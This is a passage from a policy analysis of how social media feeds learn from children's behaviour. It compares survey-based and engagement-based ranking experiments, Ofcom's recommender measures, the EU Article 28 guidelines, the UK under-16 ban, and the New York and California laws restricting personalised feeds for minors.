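Milli and colleagues also built a third feed from the same tweets. They scored each tweet 1 if the user wanted to see more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the ten with the highest scores. These tweets expressed less anger, sadness and anxiety than those in the engagement-based feed, and they made readers happier. They were also less partisan, but mainly because fewer came from the other political side. They showed less hostility towards the reader's own side, but about as much towards the other.

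People who choose their own content may choose to hear from those who agree with them. The researchers reduced this problem by breaking ties in favour of the less hostile of two tweets with equal scores. The resulting feed contained much less hostility and did not show people more of their own side. A similar problem arises for children when, for example, a girl answers "yes" to every dieting video. A tie-break won't help her, because those videos will score higher than others, so a feed that ranks by survey answers still needs a filter for harmful content.

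The third feed was also only a simulation, and nobody in the study used it for even a day. It drew on about 20 tweets per person, roughly half of them picked by the engagement algorithm. A platform choosing from thousands of posts might do better or worse.

Milli and colleagues, in the version of their paper published in 2025, cite a workshop of 18 experts from seven large platforms. The experts agreed that many platforms already predict users' answers to survey questions about individual posts and use the predictions in ranking, and that this can help to keep users. The Knight-Georgetown Institute found that platforms nevertheless often don't use surveys to rank posts directly, because answers are inconsistent, collecting enough of them is difficult, and frequent questions annoy people. Pinterest uses surveys about qualities such as "inspiration" to evaluate new models before it launches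 them.

Ranking posts by survey answers may not reduce tracking. With so few answers, a company will be tempted to predict the missing ones from watch time and clicks, and it would then collect as much behavioural data as before. To avoid this, it would have to restrict the prediction model to the user's own answers, the topics they chose and the content of the posts.

### Clearing the profile

A reset deletes the interests a platform has inferred and lets the user start again. This helps somebody whose feed has become unbearable, because they do not have to reject videos one by one.

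A reset does not change the process that produced the feed. If the girl in the dieting example resets her feed and still spends twice as long on dieting videos, they will be back at 57% six days later. The reset gives her time, which may be enough if she is already recovering and is less drawn to the videos.

A platform could also delete old behaviour automatically. In the same example, a reset every three days would keep dieting below 8% of the feed. It would also delete the record of her interest in football, unless the platform kept the topics she had chosen herself. Automatic resets that keep chosen topics seem better than a reset button alone, because they don't depend on a distressed teenager remembering to press it.

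If a platform resets a feed by clearing its inferences but leaves the list of followed accounts alone, the old recommendations will continue to influence the feed through those accounts, as they did in the experiment on X. A reset feed also still contains whatever the platform shows to new accounts. In Xue and colleagues' audit, that included some harmful videos even when the accounts only scrolled passively.

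### *Better Feeds* and long-term value

*Better Feeds* (2025), a Knight-Georgetown Institute report prepared by sixteen experts, argues that platforms have options besides today's feeds and chronological order. It wants them to aim at "long-term user value", meaning outcomes that match people's deliberate, forward-looking preferences and aspirations. A platform could ask users for their preferences directly, use surveys or quality ratings, or predict the answers. It could also give weight to signals that are deliberate, clear or take some effort, so that filling in a form about what you want to see would count for more than pausing on a video.

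The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* summary sets out the main recommendations:

- Platforms should publish the data and weights behind their feeds, along with the measures they use to judge the teams that build them.
- Users should have an easy choice of recommender systems, including at least one that aims at long-term value, and platforms should honour what users ask to see or block.
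- Children should get a feed that aims at long-term value by default. If a platform doesn't know enough to provide one, it should give them a non-personalised feed.
- Platforms should run experiments lasting at least 12 months, publish the results and let independent auditors check them.

Turning this into law requires definitions, and those in the institute's model clauses have some odd results. They count likes and dislikes as engagement data, alongside watch time, but search queries as "user-provided data", which a children's feed may use. A platform could therefore base a girl's recommendations on her search for ways to eat less, although people often search out of curiosity or distress. It is also unclear how to classify "not interested". It is a reaction to a post, like a dislike, but users can also use it to tell the platform what to block, and the clauses require platforms to follow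 such instructions.

A bigger gap is that the clauses allow a children's feed to use predictions of user-provided data and do not restrict what goes into those predictions. A platform could record every time a teenager pauses, use the pauses to predict how she would answer a survey, and rank her feed by the result. The feed would have a different goal, but the platform would track her just as much. The institute accepts this to some extent, since it says that better feeds may still be personalised and use some engagement data. That may satisfy people who mainly want better recommendations, but it will not satisfy those who object to the tracking itself.

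The fallback for children is stricter, because a non-personalised feed cannot use any of the child's own data. Such a feed might be a popularity chart, with the weaknesses described above. The clauses separate moderation and filtering from ranking, so the platform could still remove harmful posts from the chart.

### Relevance and discovery

A feed that uses less data about its users will usually hold their attention less well. The election experiment found this on Facebook and Instagram, and Gauthier and colleagues found that switching users from a chronological feed to X's algorithm raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. A company that sells advertising loses revenue when engagement falls. Lower engagement less clearly harms users, who in the Twitter study wanted the algorithm's choices only 0.06 standard deviations more than the newest tweets.

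That small difference probably understates what a teenager would lose on TikTok. The people in the Twitter study said they followed at least 50 accounts, so they had already chosen a decent feed for themselves, unlike a child who follows six friends. She would also miss some useful videos she would not have thought to look for. The Future of Privacy Forum (2026), a think tank, lists helping young people find relevant resources among the benefits of personalisation, but acknowledges that feeds based on their interests may steer them towards harmful content. A boy whose father drinks may never search for help or tick a box about it, but he might watch a video by someone who grew up in the same situation.

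Changing the goal of a feed seems to have fewer drawbacks than removing personalisation. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker et al., 2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025. A browser extension changed the first 30 to 50 items that each platform sent, before the user saw them. One ranking raised posts showing qualities such as compassion and curiosity, a second also lowered posts containing insults or outrage, and the others replaced some posts or added news. The researchers randomly assigned 9,386 adults to one of the five rankings or to the platforms' own.

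Across all five rankings, active use fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X. Hostility between supporters of the two parties fell slightly, by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Users reported slightly worse experiences, and their wellbeing did not detectably change. However, the extension worked only on desktop computers, and the platforms had already used people's behaviour to select most of the posts. The experiment therefore supports changing the last step of the process but provides little evidence about a feed without tracking.

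None of these experiments set out to study children. *Multimodal perceptual curation for cognitive autonomy in Generation Z decision making* came closer in age, asking Chinese undergraduates to replace personalised feeds with time-ordered, subscription or friend-based ones for 14 days. It examined how varied their content seemed and how much they felt in control of their decisions, but not their exposure to self-harm or eating disorder posts. The case for giving such feeds to 13-year-olds therefore rests on how the feedback loop works and on results from adults.

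### Why the default matters

Even a good alternative feed has little effect if hardly anyone switches to it. In the experiment on X, 76% of participants had been using the algorithmic feed, which was the default. Some no doubt preferred it, but others had probably never thought about the setting. The Knight-Georgetown Institute describes existing controls as limited and underused, and says that offering choices at sign-up, instead of deep in the settings, can lead people to use them more.

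Suppose an alternative feed halves the number of harmful posts a teenager sees. If the feed is optional and 5% of teenagers choose it, average exposure falls by 2.5%. If it is the default and 30% switch back to the old feed, average exposure falls by 35%. Both figures assume that all the teenagers started with the same exposure. The teenagers most drawn to harmful content may be the most likely to switch back, which would reduce the benefit. A platform could also make the alternative tedious on purpose, so the institute's model clauses forbid platforms from lowering the quality of a service because of the rules.

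Longer tests may also change how large the drawbacks of the alternatives appear. The Knight-Georgetown Institute gives the example of a platform that sends fewer annoying notifications. Daily use may dip at first, so the team drops the idea, even though people might have been more satisfied and more likely to stay over several months. A platform can detect such effects by keeping a "holdout" group on the old version for a year and comparing it with everyone else. Most platforms don't run holdouts for longer than a business quarter.

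This method needs some changes for children's feeds. If a platform discovers that it is recommending suicide content to 13-year-olds, it shouldn't leave a group of them on the old version until the year is over. Satisfaction is also an inadequate measure for teenagers who want harmful content. In its recommendations for countries outside the United States, *Better Feeds* also asks platforms to measure and publish the harm their recommender systems do to at-risk groups. Reviewers' labels, like those suggested earlier for calibrating a filter, could provide part of that measure.

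## British and European rules on the signals behind children's feeds

In Britain, Ofcom's code mainly covers what recommender systems show children. Platforms should keep suspected harmful posts away from children, whatever signals they use to rank posts. The European Commission's guidelines also cover the signals themselves, and favour those children give on purpose over those a platform infers. Neither set of rules bans behavioural signals.

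### Ofcom's three measures

The *Online Safety Act 2023* imposes the duties, and Ofcom's code recommends ways to meet them. A company that adopts the recommended measures counts as complying with the duties they relate to. It may take other measures instead, but it must then record what it did and how that meets the duties, and have particular regard to users' privacy and freedom of expression.

Three of the measures concern recommender systems in parts of a service that children can reach.

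| Measure | Services it applies to | What the service should do |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | Those at medium or high risk of any kind of primary priority content | Exclude suspected primary priority content from the feed |
| E2 | Those at medium or high risk of priority content other than bullying, or of non-designated content | Exclude suspected content of these kinds, or give it low prominence |
| E3 | Those with more than 7 million monthly British users and a medium or high risk of two or more kinds of harmful content other than bullying | Let users give negative feedback, and act on it |

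Under E1 and E2, a platform should act on suspicion, before a moderator has looked at the post. It should use whatever information is reasonably available, such as tags and labels, the uploader's record, users' reports and the output of its own software. If a moderator then clears the post, the measures no longer apply.

The list of available information also includes negative feedback. When children press "not interested" on a video, the platform should give that appropriate weight in deciding what to withhold from other children.

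Ofcom does not prescribe a type of classifier or say how strongly a platform must suspect that content is harmful before acting. A classifier with the high threshold in the earlier example would miss 300 of 1,000 self-harm videos, and E1 contains no figure for deciding whether that is too many.

E2 lets platforms either exclude a post or demote it, even after moderators have confirmed that it is harmful. When choosing, platforms should consider their own risk assessment, including the risks to different age groups. Ofcom doesn't define "low prominence" numerically, but the measure concerns where the post ends up in the feed. A penalty that watch time can cancel, as in the earlier dieting example, would therefore be hard to defend.

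Bullying, the kind of harmful content that children most often recall, triggers none of the three measures. This is probably because a system can't easily detect bullying without knowing who is involved, since a photograph captioned "nice hair" may be a compliment or part of a bullying campaign. Ofcom relies more on other measures against bullying, such as letting children block accounts and turn off comments.

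### How much the feedback button has to do

Under E3, children should be able to give negative feedback on any post that the recommender system shows them. The platform should then remove the post from that child's feed and make similar posts less likely to appear. Other users must not be able to see who gave the feedback or how many people did.

Ofcom does not say how much less likely such recommendations must become, or for how long. Outside estimates of how much YouTube's "not interested" button reduces them range from 11% to 88%. Even a button at the low end of that range could arguably satisfy E3. YouTube offered these controls years before the code existed, so the measure may have required little change there.

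E3 also leaves gaps. A video app with 5 million British users, most of them teenagers, would be too small to have to provide a button. A huge fitness app whose only serious risk was eating disorder content would not have to provide one either. Both would still have to filter their feeds.

Under another measure, a large service with more than one such risk should explain what the action will do when a child blocks an account, reports a post or uses a feedback tool to mark a post as harmful. The measure doesn't require an explanation when a child simply presses "not interested", although the effect of that is probably the hardest to guess.

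### Who and what the British measures cover

E1, E2 and E3 protect every British user unless the service has used highly effective age assurance to establish that the user is an adult. A 40-year-old who has never had an age check should get the same filtering as a 14-year-old, and a service that does no age checks should filter every user's feed. This prevents children from avoiding the filtering by entering a false birth date, but some adults lose access to legal material.

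A platform can still rank the remaining posts by predicted watch time. If a girl pauses on dieting videos that no tag, report or classifier has flagged, the feedback loop works as it did before. This limitation is serious because tools built to detect rule violations miss most worrying content, according to Meta's own research.

Ofcom's definition of a content recommender system also excludes software that suggests accounts to follow. If such software recommended twenty dieting accounts to a girl, E1 and E2 would not apply to the suggestions, though both could apply later, when the content recommender system ranks those accounts' posts in her feed.

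### The European preference for explicit signals

Article 28 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms accessible to minors to take "appropriate and proportionate measures" for their privacy, safety and security. Article 19 exempts most companies with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in turnover from this duty. Article 28 also bans advertising based on profiling minors, but it contains no specific rule for feeds. The detail is in the European Commission's *Guidelines on measures to ensure a high level of privacy* (2025). The Commission adopted them that July after consulting on a draft in May.

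The guidelines distinguish "explicit user-provided signals" from "implicit engagement-based signals". Explicit signals include topic choices, survey answers, reports and feedback such as "Show me less" or "This makes me feel uncomfortable". Implicit signals, such as viewing time and click-through rates, are those that a platform infers from browsing. The Commission does not clearly place likes, follows or searches in either group, so platforms have some discretion in classifying them.

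The final text differs from the draft, which the EDPB reproduced with its comments, in several important ways.

| Subject | Draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit signals | Prioritise them over implicit signals | Prioritise them |
| Implicit signals | Called "ambiguous", but with no separate test | Use them only after assessing whether this is in the minor's best interests, and with safeguards |
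| Tracking on the platform | No reliance on "on-going" collection that captures all or most activity | No reliance on behavioural data so extensive that it captures all or most activity |
| Tracking elsewhere | No reliance on it | No reliance on it |
| Aim of the ranking | Not only or mainly to maximise time and engagement | Prioritise accuracy, diversity, inclusivity and fairness |
| Feed without profiling | Ensure that minors can choose one | Assess whether it is appropriate to ensure that choice |

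The final version is weaker in some respects. It no longer expressly ranks explicit signals above implicit ones, and this part of the guidelines no longer warns against maximising engagement. "Accuracy" is a poor replacement, because a model that correctly predicts that a girl will watch 80% of a dieting video is accurate. But the final version is stronger on watch time. Under the draft, a platform could have used it as a second-rank signal without justification, whereas now the platform should first consider whether using it is good for the child.

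Under this wording, a platform should assess "whether" implicit signals are in a minor's best interests, but the text does not explicitly say that it may use them only if they are. That is still the natural reading, because the assessment would otherwise be pointless. The larger difficulty is that the company makes the assessment itself. An honest assessment at Instagram would have to address Meta's own study of teenagers who felt bad about their bodies.

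### What it means to prioritise a signal

A platform could claim to prioritise explicit signals by giving them bigger weights, but this may change very little. In X's published weights from August 2026, a like counts for 125 times as much as a second of viewing (0.5 against 0.004). Suppose the system predicts a 2% chance that a user will like a post and expects the user to spend 20 seconds on it. The predicted like adds 0.01 to the score and the predicted viewing adds 0.08, so viewing, the implicit signal, contributes eight times as much as the like.

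Platforms could give explicit signals priority more convincingly by letting them override the others, as Instagram does when a user removes an interest. This would also fit the Commission's request that feedback have a "swift, direct and lasting impact" on recommendations. Platforms should permanently remove posts that a minor has reported or hidden, and show fewer similar posts and accounts. That is more demanding than E3, which doesn't mention duration. In the TikTok audit, rejected topics came back in five of 15 runs once the accounts started watching them again, so it would be hard to describe the effect of the feedback as lasting.

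Minors can use explicit signals to request harmful content. Under the European guidelines, platforms should therefore also prevent recommendations that could endanger minors, particularly through repetition. Examples include content that promotes dieting or unrealistic beauty standards. An ordinary weight-loss video could fit this description but not Britain's category of eating disorder content. The guidelines also count search suggestions and recommended contacts as recommendations, so they cover some routes to harmful content that E1 and E2 leave out.

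### Limits on tracking, and resets

The rule on tracking outside the platform is that a minor's recommendations should not rely on it at all. This does more for privacy than for the content of the feed, because the feedback loop needs only what happens inside the app.

Inside the app, the test is whether the data capture "all or most" of a minor's activities. Suppose a platform records viewing time for a random third of the videos a girl watches. It no longer has data on most of her viewing, but dieting videos will still make up about the same share of the recorded time as of her total time. The estimate of her interests will be noisier but no lower on average, so the loop can continue. Collecting less behavioural data protects her only if the platform also reduces how much the data influence the ranking.

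Minors should also be able to reset their feeds "completely and permanently". The EDPB asked whether this meant that the option should always be available or that a child could reset the feed once and for all. The Commission kept the phrase without answering. A reset would end the feedback loop if the phrase means that the platform must never infer interests from behaviour again, but if it means only that the old profile is permanently deleted, the platform could start building a new one from the next video the child watches.

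Platforms should also explain why they recommended each post and which signals they used. A girl might then learn that a video appeared because she had lingered on three others like it. Few children would read every explanation, but one could help a child who was already wondering why her feed had become so bleak. The guidelines also ask platforms to let children choose topics at sign-up and regularly afterwards.

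### The right to a feed without profiling

Article 38 of the Digital Services Act also requires very large platforms, including TikTok, Instagram and YouTube, to offer a version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling. They don't have to make that version the default.

The Commission's draft would in effect have extended Article 38 to online platforms of every size, according to Mason Hayes & Curran, an Irish law firm. The final text asks platforms to assess whether minors should have the option of a feed not based on profiling, and leaves the Article 38 duty on the largest platforms unchanged. Any platform that offers such a feed should also assess whether to make it the default for minors.

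That second assessment could matter more than the first, because a default applies even to teenagers who would never change a setting. A platform that has already decided its personalised feed is safe is unlikely to conclude that teenagers need a different one.

### The force of the guidelines

The European Commission's guidelines on Article 28 are not law, but the Commission calls them a "significant and meaningful benchmark" for judging compliance and says it will apply them, which limits its own discretion. National authorities may also draw on them. A platform that adopts every recommendation does not automatically comply with the Article, which only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret authoritatively.

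The British position is almost the reverse. A company that implements the measures in Ofcom's code has legal protection even if its feed remains disappointing. In the EU, a company could follow the guidelines and still lose a case, or ignore one of them and show that it had protected children in another way. Mason Hayes & Curran expect regulators to look unfavourably on platforms that ignore the guidelines, whatever their formal status.

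Data-protection authorities, acting through the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), had noted that parts of the draft also fell under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. They asked the Commission to mention data minimisation and transparency in the passage on signals, and it added both principles. They also asked what "on-going collection" meant in practice, and the Commission dropped the phrase.

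The authorities wanted the introduction to state that only they can judge compliance with the GDPR. The Commission put a softer version in a footnote, warning that following the guidelines does not guarantee compliance with data-protection law and encouraging regulators to cooperate. A platform that uses watch-time data may therefore need to satisfy one regulator that its ranking is good for children and another that it may process the data at all.

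### Ofcom's demands and the companies' answers

On 12 March 2026, more than seven months after Britain's duties came into force, Ofcom wrote to Facebook, Instagram, Roblox, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. It demanded that platforms stop pushing harmful content to children in their feeds. Its three other demands concerned grooming, testing new products on children, and minimum ages. The companies had seven weeks to reply.

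Ofcom prioritised Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube in its demand for safer feeds. The demand did not apply to Roblox because it recommends games instead of an endless stream of posts. Snapchat was not a priority and did not comment on the demand.

Meta was the only company to promise something new for feeds, saying it would extend Instagram's "13+" setting to Facebook. It also mentioned improvements to the AI systems that remove harmful posts and keep them out of recommendations. TikTok and YouTube did not commit to any significant changes. Both said their feeds were already safe for children, described their existing protections and referred Ofcom to their answers to its separate, legally binding questions.

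TikTok sent a confidential reply explaining how its recommender system works and how it protects children. Its public blog post covered underage accounts, grooming and other safety topics. La Télé's *Londres ouvre une enquête sur TikTok pour protection des enfants* (2026) reports that when Ofcom opened its investigation into TikTok's age checks and content protections in July, the company told the news agency AFP that it was rigorous about providing age-appropriate experiences. Outsiders can't assess that claim without data on what children of each age see.

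Ofcom called the responses on feeds seriously concerning and began examining the companies' answers about how they detect harmful content and rank posts. It is also considering newer powers to require a report by an independent expert and to observe a company's systems remotely while they run. Observation would be a big improvement on written answers, because a description of a filter doesn't show how many harmful posts get through it.

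### Risk assessments and requests for data

Whether E1, E2 and E3 apply depends on a service's level of risk, and companies assess that level themselves. A service that wrongly rates its risk of suicide and eating disorder content as low could conclude that it need not follow E1. Ofcom has examined more than a hundred risk assessments and found unacceptable problems in many of them. After Ofcom's feedback, many services changed their ratings, and Snap made significant changes in several key areas.

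On 6 October 2026, Ofcom opened a formal investigation into Meta's risk assessments. *Investigation into Meta’s compliance with illegal content risk assessment duties* (2026) also covers the assessment of risks to children. The outcome could determine which of the ranking measures Meta has to follow, although the case is not directly about Instagram's ranking.

Companies are also resisting Ofcom's requests for information. Stanciuc (2026), in *Meta, TikTok and X challenge Ofcom over Online Safety Act data demands*, reports that X described one as "the most burdensome" it had received from any regulator. Large requests cost money, and a regulator can ask for more than it needs. But platforms hold nearly all the data on what children see, so without such requests Ofcom would have to rely on surveys and test accounts.

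Sir Ian Cheshire, Ofcom's chair, told MPs on 20 October that the regulator was moving from writing codes to securing compliance. He said the aim was to change companies' behaviour, not just to issue fines (Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). He argued that Ofcom had to write the codes first because it could not enforce rules that did not yet exist.

### European cases on feed design

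The European Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok in February 2024 and against Meta in May 2024. Both cases concern whether the platforms' design encourages compulsive use and draws young people into "rabbit holes". In February 2026, the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's design was addictive and broke the Digital Services Act, citing infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender system. TikTok rejected the finding, which is not a final decision.

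The finding relied on the duty of very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. This duty is separate from Article 28, and the guidelines do not interpret it. Europe's most direct challenge to a personalised feed therefore does not depend on the guidelines' preference for explicit signals. If the finding stands, TikTok might have to change its recommender system for adults too.

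The South China Morning Post's *EU demands ‘youth mode’ to protect children from addictive social media features* (2026), an AFP story from July, reports a further EU call to protect children from the same four features. The guidelines already advise against exposing minors to infinite scrolling and autoplay video, and ask platforms to avoid notifications timed to regain their attention. Switching these features off might shorten a girl's session without changing which videos came first, so to address the feedback loop, a youth mode would also need to cover the recommender system.

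### Britain's restriction for under-16s

Britain has meanwhile decided to keep younger teenagers off most social media. A consultation from March to May 2026 drew more than 100,000 responses, according to Osborne Clarke's *UK under-16s social media ban brings comprehensive curbs on a wide range* (2026). The UK Government reports that nine in ten parents backed a ban for under-16s. Two-thirds of young people agreed with the weaker statement that under-16s should not be allowed on at least some platforms.

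The government announced the ban on 15 June in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Social media to be banned for under-16s in landmark government move* (2026). Details followed on 7 December. Under the regulations described in the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Childhood first* (2026), platforms must use highly effective age checks to keep under-16s out from 26 May 2027. The government expects the rules to cover YouTube, X, Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok, Reddit, Threads, Twitch, Discord and Pinterest. Ofcom will publish the list in May.

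A service is in scope if users can view other users' content and it meets one of two further conditions:

- It has an infinite feed.
- It uses persuasive features, such as visible likes, disappearing stories or recommender algorithms, and gives users a prominent way to interact with one another.

This test does not depend on the type of signal. A platform that replaced watch time with survey answers would still be in scope if its feed were infinite, and so would one that showed posts in time order. Companies therefore gain nothing under the ban by building a safer recommender system for 14-year-olds. They could take a service out of scope by giving the feed an end and removing the persuasive features or the prominent interaction, but it would then be a very different product.

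Messaging apps, educational services and services mainly for listening to music will remain open to under-16s. The government also plans further regulations by May to stop platforms from offering infinite feeds and similar features to people without accounts, since a 13-year-old could otherwise log out and keep scrolling.

The content measures will still matter for 16- and 17-year-olds, and for younger children who get past the checks. A 15-year-old who passes as 16 should keep the protection of E1, E2 and E3, because the platform has not shown that she is an adult, but she loses that protection if the platform wrongly classifies her as over 18. Platforms should therefore treat "over 16" and "over 18" as separate results.

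Older teenagers will also get new default settings. Out-Law's *UK social media restrictions for under-18s confirmed* describes a curfew from midnight to 6am and a default that prevents infinite scrolling. The December announcement lists the curfew and switching off autoplay, and says that teenagers will be able to turn the restricted features back on. These defaults do not stop a platform from learning from where teenagers pause in their feeds outside curfew hours.

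### The case for stronger limits

Campaigners argue that a platform should not be allowed to build a risky feed and then filter it. Amnesty's French section has complained about TikTok under the Digital Services Act. The strongest evidence for the campaigners' view comes from audits by Amnesty and the Molly Rose Foundation, which showed that feeds supplied more distressing content when a user appeared interested in it. E1 and E2 can remove posts that the platform recognises as harmful, but a rule against learning from a child's pauses would also work on posts that nobody had identified.

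SCL's *Social media to be banned for under-16s* reports that the House of Commons Education Committee called for a ban on social media for children and for restrictions on infinite scrolling, disappearing messages and algorithm-driven content for everyone under 18. These restrictions would protect 16- and 17-year-olds, who could still use the platforms under the planned ban.

I find the argument about unrecognised posts persuasive, but it supports limits on particular signals better than it supports a ban on all algorithms, since chronological feeds and popularity charts can spread harmful posts too. Banning services also removes useful material. CMS's *The UK social media ban for children* notes that the Prime Minister, when announcing the ban, accepted that it would not be "cost-free", because social media brings benefits to young people.

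### Expression, privacy and vagueness

The freedom of expression objection is strongest against E1, under which a platform should exclude a post on suspicion alone. Someone who posts about their recovery from self-harm may never learn why teenagers stopped seeing the post. The code lists appeals by people whose posts have been restricted among its safeguards for E2 but not for E1, although exclusion is the harsher treatment. Ofcom's general complaints rules may still allow an appeal under E1, but the creator has to notice the restriction first.

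The European guidelines create a similar problem. They ask platforms to act on content that users have flagged before anyone has verified that it breaks the law or the platform's rules. This protects children until a moderator reviews the content, but it also gives organised groups another way to temporarily bury posts they dislike. Fast review matters more than the wording of the rule, because a mistaken exclusion does far less damage if it lasts an hour rather than a month.

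The two systems make opposite compromises on privacy. Britain treats everyone as a possible child until an age check shows otherwise, so adults who want an unfiltered feed have to prove their age. Article 28 does not require platforms to process extra data to identify minors, which protects adults' privacy but makes it harder to know whose watch time needs special treatment. The Commission encourages platforms to adopt the protections for all users, which would avoid the need for an age check, but a company that earns money from engagement has little reason to do so voluntarily.

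Lawyers also object to how much discretion the rules give ministers. Reed Smith's *UK government gains a faster route to regulation on online safety* explains that the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026 lets a minister restrict children's access to specified services or functions by regulation. The minister can therefore impose far-reaching requirements without a new Act of Parliament. CMS add that the power has no time limit, but the minister must have regard to the responses to the 2026 consultation however old they become.

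In the EU, Mason Hayes & Curran describe Article 28 as important but vague, and several of the draft recommendations as burdensome. Companies can reasonably complain that they don't know when behavioural data capture "most" of a child's activity, or how long an effect must continue to count as "lasting". The vagueness can also benefit them, because it is hard to show that a platform has broken a rule with no clear threshold.

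Regulators could fix some of this without dictating how a recommender system works. Ofcom could say, for example, that after a child rejects a topic, similar recommendations should fall by at least half and stay down for 30 days, even if the child lingers on one. It could use matched test accounts, as in the TikTok audit, to check compliance. These figures are only illustrations, and Ofcom would need evidence to choose better ones, but any published figure would let companies, parents and researchers tell whether the button worked.

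## American laws on feeds built from minors' data

British and European rules let a platform learn from a child's behaviour if it takes precautions. New York and California have passed stricter laws that prohibit platforms from giving anyone under 18 a feed built from that user's data without a parent's consent. New York's Stop Addictive Feeds Exploitation (SAFE) for Kids Act takes effect on 25 January 2027. California's Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act, usually called SB 976, already applies to users a platform knows are minors.

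Both states restrict feeds based on the data used to build them, not on what the posts contain. Without a parent's consent, a platform may show a girl dieting posts from accounts she follows, newest first, but may not use her viewing history to recommend astronomy videos.

### What makes a feed "addictive"

These laws apply to a feed whether or not anyone proves it is addictive. The New York State Senate's *Section 1500 Definitions* defines an "addictive feed" as one that recommends, selects or prioritises users' posts based on information associated with the user or their device. California's definition, in Public.Law's *Health and Safety Code section 27000.5*, adds information "provided by the user", which includes survey answers and topic choices. Both definitions cover feeds that use such information even "in part", so a popularity chart with a small adjustment for the user's watch time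 would qualify.

Both definitions then list exceptions, which a platform can combine.

| What the platform does | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Shows posts by accounts the user chose to follow | Allowed | Allowed if audio and video do not play automatically |
| Shows posts from a page or group the user joined | Allowed | No separate exception |
| Answers a search | Allowed | Allowed if the search terms are not persistently linked to the user |
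| Blocks, raises or lowers particular posts or accounts at the user's express request | Allowed | Allowed if audio and video do not play automatically |
| Uses information that it does not keep with the user and that does not concern earlier interactions with posts | Allowed | Allowed |
| Uses privacy or accessibility settings | Allowed | Allowed |

The laws cover only services on which such feeds are a significant part. California sets no numerical threshold. New York's final rules, published on 28 July 2026, set one at 20% of the time monthly active users spend on the platform, measured over any six-month period, according to Inside Privacy's *New York Publishes Final SAFE for Kids Act Rules*. A messaging app whose users spend 50 minutes a day chatting and ten watching personalised videos would fall below the threshold, at 17%, even if the videos were the same as those on TikTok.

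### Three feeds under the two definitions

A feed ranked by watch time counts as an addictive feed under both states' laws, because watch time records the user's earlier interactions with posts and no exception covers it.

A feed of chosen topics is harder to classify. Suppose a 14-year-old ticks "football" and "cookery" when she joins, and the platform saves her choices. She has deliberately stated a preference, but the exceptions for requests concern specific posts and accounts, not subjects. New York's exception for pages and groups would help if "football" were a group she had joined. Otherwise, on a strict reading, her feed counts as addictive. If the platform asked her to choose topics at the start of each session and did not store her answers, it could use the exception for information it does not keep.

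*New York’s Final Rules for Kids Set a New Benchmark* (2026), a summary by the law firm ZwillGen, describes the New York exception as covering accounts, groups "or other sources" that a user has expressly chosen to follow. A platform could argue for a more generous reading in which a topic counts as such a source.

The third feed shows posts from followed accounts in time order and hides anything the user has marked "not interested". If it hides only the marked post, it is lawful in New York without consent, because the user has expressly asked the platform to block that post. It is lawful in California too, unless the videos play automatically. If the platform also hides similar posts, it is using the user's reaction to one post to make decisions about posts the user has not mentioned, which probably falls outside both exceptions.

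| Feed | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked by watch time | Addictive | Addictive |
| Chosen topics, saved | Probably addictive, unless the topics are groups the user joined | Probably addictive |
| Chosen topics, forgotten after each session | Not addictive | Not addictive |
| Time order, hiding only the marked posts | Not addictive | Not addictive if videos do not play automatically |
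| Time order, also hiding similar posts | Probably addictive | Probably addictive |

The last row conflicts with British policy. Ofcom's code recommends that large services respond to a child's negative feedback by making similar posts less likely to appear. In New York or California, a platform that did this for a child without parental consent could make a lawful feed unlawful. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1501* partly addresses this problem in New York by letting platforms restrict material in good faith if they consider it excessively violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable". A platform could probably rely on that clause to hide self-harm videos, but would have more trouble using it to hide videos that one girl merely finds upsetting.

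Oddly, California's condition about automatic play also makes a feed of videos by the user's own friends an addictive feed if the videos start by themselves. A popularity chart that plays videos automatically is not an addictive feed, because it uses no information about the user.

Neither state separates explicit from implicit feedback the way the European guidelines do. Both allow a few narrow kinds of explicit request and treat most other stored preferences the same way they treat watch time. Legislators could fix this by adding an exception for a user's stated wish to see more or less of a subject, but they would still have to let platforms filter the results.

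### What a parent's consent changes

Once a parent consents, New York's restriction on the feed no longer applies, and the platform can rank posts by watch time as it would for an adult. The law has no intermediate option, such as a personalised feed that uses only what the child has asked for. A parent who wants their son to get good football recommendations has to let the platform track everything he watches.

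New York's rules give the child some say. According to ZwillGen, a platform must tell a minor that the law requires parental consent, and get the minor's agreement before it contacts the parent. It must also tell the parent that the child can use the service without an addictive feed. Net Influencer's *New York Sets January 2027 Deadline* adds that parents must pass an age check themselves, that parent and child can each withdraw consent at any time, and that a platform does not have to show parents their child's search history. This matters to a teenager who has looked for advice about their sexuality or about violence at home.

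Under Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1504*, a platform may not shut out a child whose parent refuses consent. It also may not make the service worse or more expensive for that child, except as compliance requires. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's model clauses contain a similar safeguard.

Even after a parent consents, California's *Health and Safety Code section 27002*, as published by Public.Law, limits a child's access to an addictive feed to one hour a day by default, though the parent can change this. The limit meaningfully protects time for sleep and homework, but it does little about the feedback loop. At 30 seconds a video, a child could watch 120 videos in that hour, more than the 90 that the median TikTok user reportedly watches in a day.

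FindLaw's *California Code, Health and Safety Code* shows that parents can also require the app to open on a feed that uses no information about the child except age. This setting has no exception for followed accounts. Read literally, it would prevent the app from opening on posts by the child's friends, which legislators seem unlikely to have wanted.

This assumes that parents weigh the decision. Parents who already help their children get round age limits would presumably click "agree". How much the two laws reduce tracking will depend on how many other parents do the same.

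### Proving that a user is an adult

In New York, a platform must establish that a user is an adult before it provides an addictive feed without parental consent. Adults who don't want to take an age check will therefore get the children's version. Platforms may use document checks, age estimation or age inference, but a platform that accepts government identification must also offer another method.

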